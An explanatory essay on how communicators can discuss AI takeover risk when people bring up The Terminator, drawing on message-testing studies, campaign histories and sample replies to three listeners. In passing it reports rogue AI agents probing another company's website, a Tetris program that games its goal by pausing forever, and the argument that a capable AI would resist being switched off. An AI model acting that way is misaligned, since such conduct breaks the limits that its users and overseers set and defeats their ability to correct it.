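The case for saying no is stronger when the listeners are engineers or officials. Busy people often decide within a minute whether an idea deserves their attention, and many engineers take pride in being practical. They may suspect that someone who brings up a film got the worry from it, which would make the warning less persuasive, as in Ruth's case. Members of the public have less reason to care whether a conversation sounds professional, and a familiar film may keep them listening. This difference between audiences is plausible, but the studies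 of film images and warnings didn't test engineers or officials separately.

### Talking about jobs and children instead

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that campaigns should start with harms people can easily relate to their own lives. They think AI takeover is harder to relate to because people fear death, have no personal experience of anything like it, and have a poor grasp of exponential growth. People tend to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic to them. The researchers acknowledge that they are applying general psychology and have no experiments that test this directly for AI.

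Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" had a small peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Searches show curiosity, but the researchers warn that they don't reliably predict lasting political action.

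Their message test, in which jobs and children scored highest and extinction lowest, is more informative, but it also has a weakness. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could drag down a whole theme's average. This happened to mental health, which came out neutral without a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt "what's even real anymore". The result for extinction does look consistent across groups. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most of them, and came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

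Later evidence supports only part of the larger claim, that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise the public. Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, but the share of Americans who named AI unprompted then rose by ten points in eight months. Still, in a poll from May and June 2026, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. That poll came before most of the summer's news about rogue agents, so the figure may be higher now.

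Some people have mobilised. In March 2026, protesters gathered outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic to oppose the AI race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Coverage showing a dense crowd and a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner was AI-generated, so it is a poor guide to who came or why. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a PauseAI conference where volunteers made signs, learned to lobby, met politicians and held a protest. But these are committed activists, and Transformer argues that the movement needs a broader base. Trippenbach and colleagues had already suggested that people in the movement are unusually good at facing messages about death.

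Blaming the extinction message alone is also unfair. News coverage of AI and jobs was common in those three years, and it didn't produce a mass movement either.

The events of 2026 also make it harder to separate near-term harms from takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues reason that people respond to concrete examples that come easily to mind. When they ran their test in October 2025, the best-known examples were teenagers who had died after talking to chatbots. A year later, the best-known examples included AI agents that had looked for weaknesses in another company's website. Such an incident is real and recent and involves losing control of AI, so their reasoning suggests that it should work better than an abstract warning about extinction.

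They hope that campaigns about near harms will also reduce the larger danger. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against a takeover. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single cause, "the environment". But they concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. People who join a campaign to save their jobs may also want retraining or compensation, which would do nothing to prevent a takeover.

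This advice is for planning a campaign, and it fits less well when someone asks about *The Terminator*. Changing the subject to jobs would look evasive, and a listener who later learned that the speaker was worried about extinction might feel tricked. The speaker can discuss both. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, brought up his job and the film without a campaigner's prompting. Someone talking to him could start with self-driving trucks and ask what happens when companies also hand over to AI the decisions that managers and generals make.

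### New stories, and the example of asteroids

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other threats, wants people to imagine something other than The Terminator. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". The institute has since run a competition in which teams invent worlds where AI has gone well, and helped set up a contest for television scripts. The winning script is about a rare murder in a peaceful town where AI serves every resident equally.

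Javorsky argues that people can't steer towards a good future they haven't imagined. Someone who can picture only ruin may find it hard to say what governments should do. But audiences already know plenty of friendly machines, and a story in which AI works well may suggest that AI will turn out well by itself. The story about the town with the murder doesn't sound like it would teach viewers why safe AI is hard to build. Few people will see an unproduced script, and the institute's contests don't seem to have led to any study of what audiences learn.

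Yglesias would prefer films that raise the right problem. He suggests adapting *The Caves of Steel*, an Isaac Asimov novel in which robots obey three laws, because journalists could then explain why the laws wouldn't work. One reason, which Yudkowsky gave Harris, is that the first law forbids a robot from letting anyone come to harm through inaction. There is always a tiny chance that someone will, so the robot would never get round to following an order. That's a good lesson, but the hit film *I, Robot* already featured Asimov's laws, and the public doesn't seem to have learned much about AI safety from it.

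Communicators who hope for a film that changes politics often mention asteroids. In Ord's account, scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then won support from both parties in the US Congress for a programme to find dangerous asteroids. In 1994 a comet hit Jupiter and left a mark the size of the Earth. Two films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, followed in 1998 and drew wide public attention. Astronomers have now found about 95% of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres across.

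skluug quotes part of this story to show that fiction can build support for reducing a risk. But in Ord's telling, the astronomers had already won over politicians before the films came out, and people had recently watched a real collision. He thinks they "got a bit lucky", and isn't very optimistic that other risks will follow the same course. One of his interviewers pointed out that films about AI and pandemics exist too. AI has had more famous films than asteroids for decades, so films alone clearly aren't enough. It may have lacked an event like the comet, and the incidents of 2026 could turn out to be one.

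Asteroids are also easier to agree about than AI risk. Nobody disputes what a ten-kilometre rock would do, and once astronomers have found one they can calculate its path. One country could afford the search, and no company makes money from asteroids that might hit us. Even so, the films misled people about the solution. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the methods for deflecting asteroids would work on one large enough to threaten human extinction. A film can apparently help a cause despite such errors, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use *The Terminator* to explain AI risk.

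In April 2026, Sam Harris and the technology critic Tristan Harris compared AI with nuclear war and discussed the influence of *The Day After*, according to The Singju Post (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues also consider the film a success, but they doubt that a film about AI could have the same effect. Viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but there has been no AI takeover for people to remember.

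### What campaigners against killer robots did

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots faced the same problem a decade earlier. Charli Carpenter interviewed its leading figures and attended its main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). According to Carpenter's *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), scientists concerned about autonomous weapons asked established disarmament groups for help, but the groups refused because they feared people would treat the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood-style fears. Newspapers had been illustrating stories about military robots with film references since at least 2007.

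When the groups launched a campaign in 2013, they put the embarrassing phrase "killer robots" in its name. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter that science fiction becomes "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentions it. He thought it was very effective to bring it up, then drop it and talk about the real world. In its first press release, the campaign said it wasn't talking about the Terminator. Its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

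The campaigners also used different terms for different audiences. In press releases they wrote "killer robots" because ordinary people would understand it. With governments and military lawyers, they talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". AI safety advocates could do the same, as long as the two versions agree, since officials also read newspapers. But advocates can't control the pictures that run with articles. Writers told Carpenter they were dismayed when editors added Hollywood images to theirs.

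Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, suggests that popular culture can also act as a "lubricant" among people who work on policy. A silly film comparison can make an argument less tense and give opponents something to laugh about together. That is a good reason not to stiffen when an official jokes about Skynet.

The campaign got its subject onto the United Nations agenda, but we can't tell whether a more sober name would have worked as well. The campaigners could also move from the joke to discussing real hardware more easily than someone warning about a future AI takeover.

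### When the film is a way to dismiss the danger

Some people mention *The Terminator* to end the conversation. When governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner brought up the film in the formal debate. But Nils Melzer, an invited expert, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Another invited expert, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, accused the campaigners of relying on hype. Avoiding the film didn't protect the campaigners from the comparison.

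AI researchers have used it in the same way. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that compares the influence of *The Terminator* on views of AI with that of *Jaws* on views of sharks. In the article, Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, says of uncontrollable AI that "that's not going to happen". The article's main reason was that AI could only just manage tasks such as board games and recognising faces, which stopped being true long ago. Ali Crawford's *Science Fiction Won’t Kill You, but the Terms of Service Will* (2025), published by the Washington research centre CSET, also sets killer robots aside. It uses other science fiction, including *Black Mirror* and *Her*, to argue that the true danger is corporate systems that quietly change how people behave, but both dangers could be real.

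*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* argues that stories about doom usually have a single villain, whereas companies run many separate copies of their AI, so if one copy turned evil, people would have the others to help them. It adds that film AIs have their own goals, whereas real ones don't set theirs, and that nobody has a reason to give real AIs much freedom.

These are real arguments, and a communicator should answer them without debating films. Copies of the same system are likely to share the same flaws, so they may not be much help against each other. As for freedom, companies now sell AI agents because they can work for long periods without supervision. If the critic has no argument beyond the resemblance, it helps to ask which part of the film they find impossible. If they answer "time travel", they haven't objected to the warning itself, but a critic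 who says that a machine would never want power has raised the same doubt as Thorstad and deserves a serious reply.

Wilson often heard two other objections from friends and family. Some said that people always panic about new technology and the disaster never comes. He replied that no law of nature guarantees humans will survive, and that nuclear weapons have been less of a disaster partly because people worried about them. Others said a machine has no desires, so it would have no reason to turn on us. He had some success answering them with a short explanation of instrumental goals or examples of AI systems that follow their instructions too literally. Telling people that experts were concerned worked on some but not others.

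His own small experiment gives a reason not to trust such impressions. He had 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four texts. The explanation of literal and instrumental goals, which had seemed to work well in conversation, raised concern the least, and a story about gradually losing control raised it the most. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't confirm his impression.

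### Three listeners

The advice that communicators give about *The Terminator* varies a lot in how much evidence there is for it.

| Advice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Don't assume that the film will spoil a warning | Data, though indirect: pictures of Skynet and Ultron beside a one-sentence warning made people less supportive of AI |
| Explain how a takeover could happen without malice | Partly data: short explanations often raise people's estimates, but nobody knows which explanation works best |
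| Agree with the comparison, then correct it at once | Judgement, mainly that of skluug and Yglesias |
| Avoid the film with engineers and officials | Judgement |
| Use jobs and children to win attention for a campaign | Data on which messages Americans find compelling, which may not be the ones that change their minds |
| Give worried people something to do | Judgement, and campaigners' accounts of their own work |

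Suppose Ruth's father has never connected AI with extinction. He uses a chatbot for recipes, and asks what AI safety is. A communicator might say:

> "Companies are trying to build AI that's better than people at almost everything. Nobody knows yet how to make sure it will do what we want. If it doesn't, we might not be able to stop it, and it could take control or even kill us all. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, is worried about this."

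He hasn't mentioned a film, so the reply doesn't either, which avoids starting with a picture that will need correcting. If he asks whether this is like *The Terminator*, the speaker can say that the basic idea is the same, but the AI wouldn't need a robot body. The reply mentions Hinton to show that respectable people take the danger seriously, but appeals to experts have mixed results, so that is the part to leave out if time is short.

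Few people like him will ever meet an AI safety researcher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI has therefore started paying popular YouTubers. The videos on its own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. View counts measure reach, but they don't measure whether the videos convinced anyone.

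Ruth knows the idea and half regards it as a joke. When the subject comes up, she laughs and says, "So, Skynet?"

> "It's a bit like that, but without the time travel or the robots with guns. The worry is that a machine will do something we didn't intend and won't let us stop it. It doesn't have to hate us. Someone once trained a program not to lose at Tetris, and it learned to pause the game for ever. A far more capable AI with a mistake like that in its goal would have a reason to stop us turning it off, because it couldn't achieve the goal if it were off."

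The Tetris program in one of Wilson's texts gives Ruth a picture to replace the resentful robot. It's funny, which suits the tone she has set, and it shows a machine going wrong without any feelings. But it only illustrates a goal that differs from what people wanted, and a program pausing a game is no evidence that a future AI would seek power. If Ruth points this out, she understands the argument well enough to hear the longer version, including why some philosophers doubt it.

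A colleague of Ruth's has followed the news about rogue agents and is already frightened. She says it feels like living in the first ten minutes of *The Terminator*, and asks whether anyone can do anything.

> "Yes. Governments could require companies to let outsiders test their most powerful systems before release, and make them pay if those systems do serious harm. You could write to your representative, say why this matters to you, and ask for a meeting. If you don't hear back, you could write again. Local groups can show you how."

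She doesn't need another explanation of the danger, and correcting her about Skynet would waste her attention. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* praises organisers who kept following up with their representatives and talked to people at festivals. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* gives similar advice, citing a maths teacher in Australia with no political connections who began contacting politicians in early 2025 and found that direct, personal contact worked. These are activists' own accounts, and a politician who agrees to a meeting may still do nothing. Before recommending a group, the speaker should also tell her what it wants, since she may support safety tests but not PauseAI's call for a pause.
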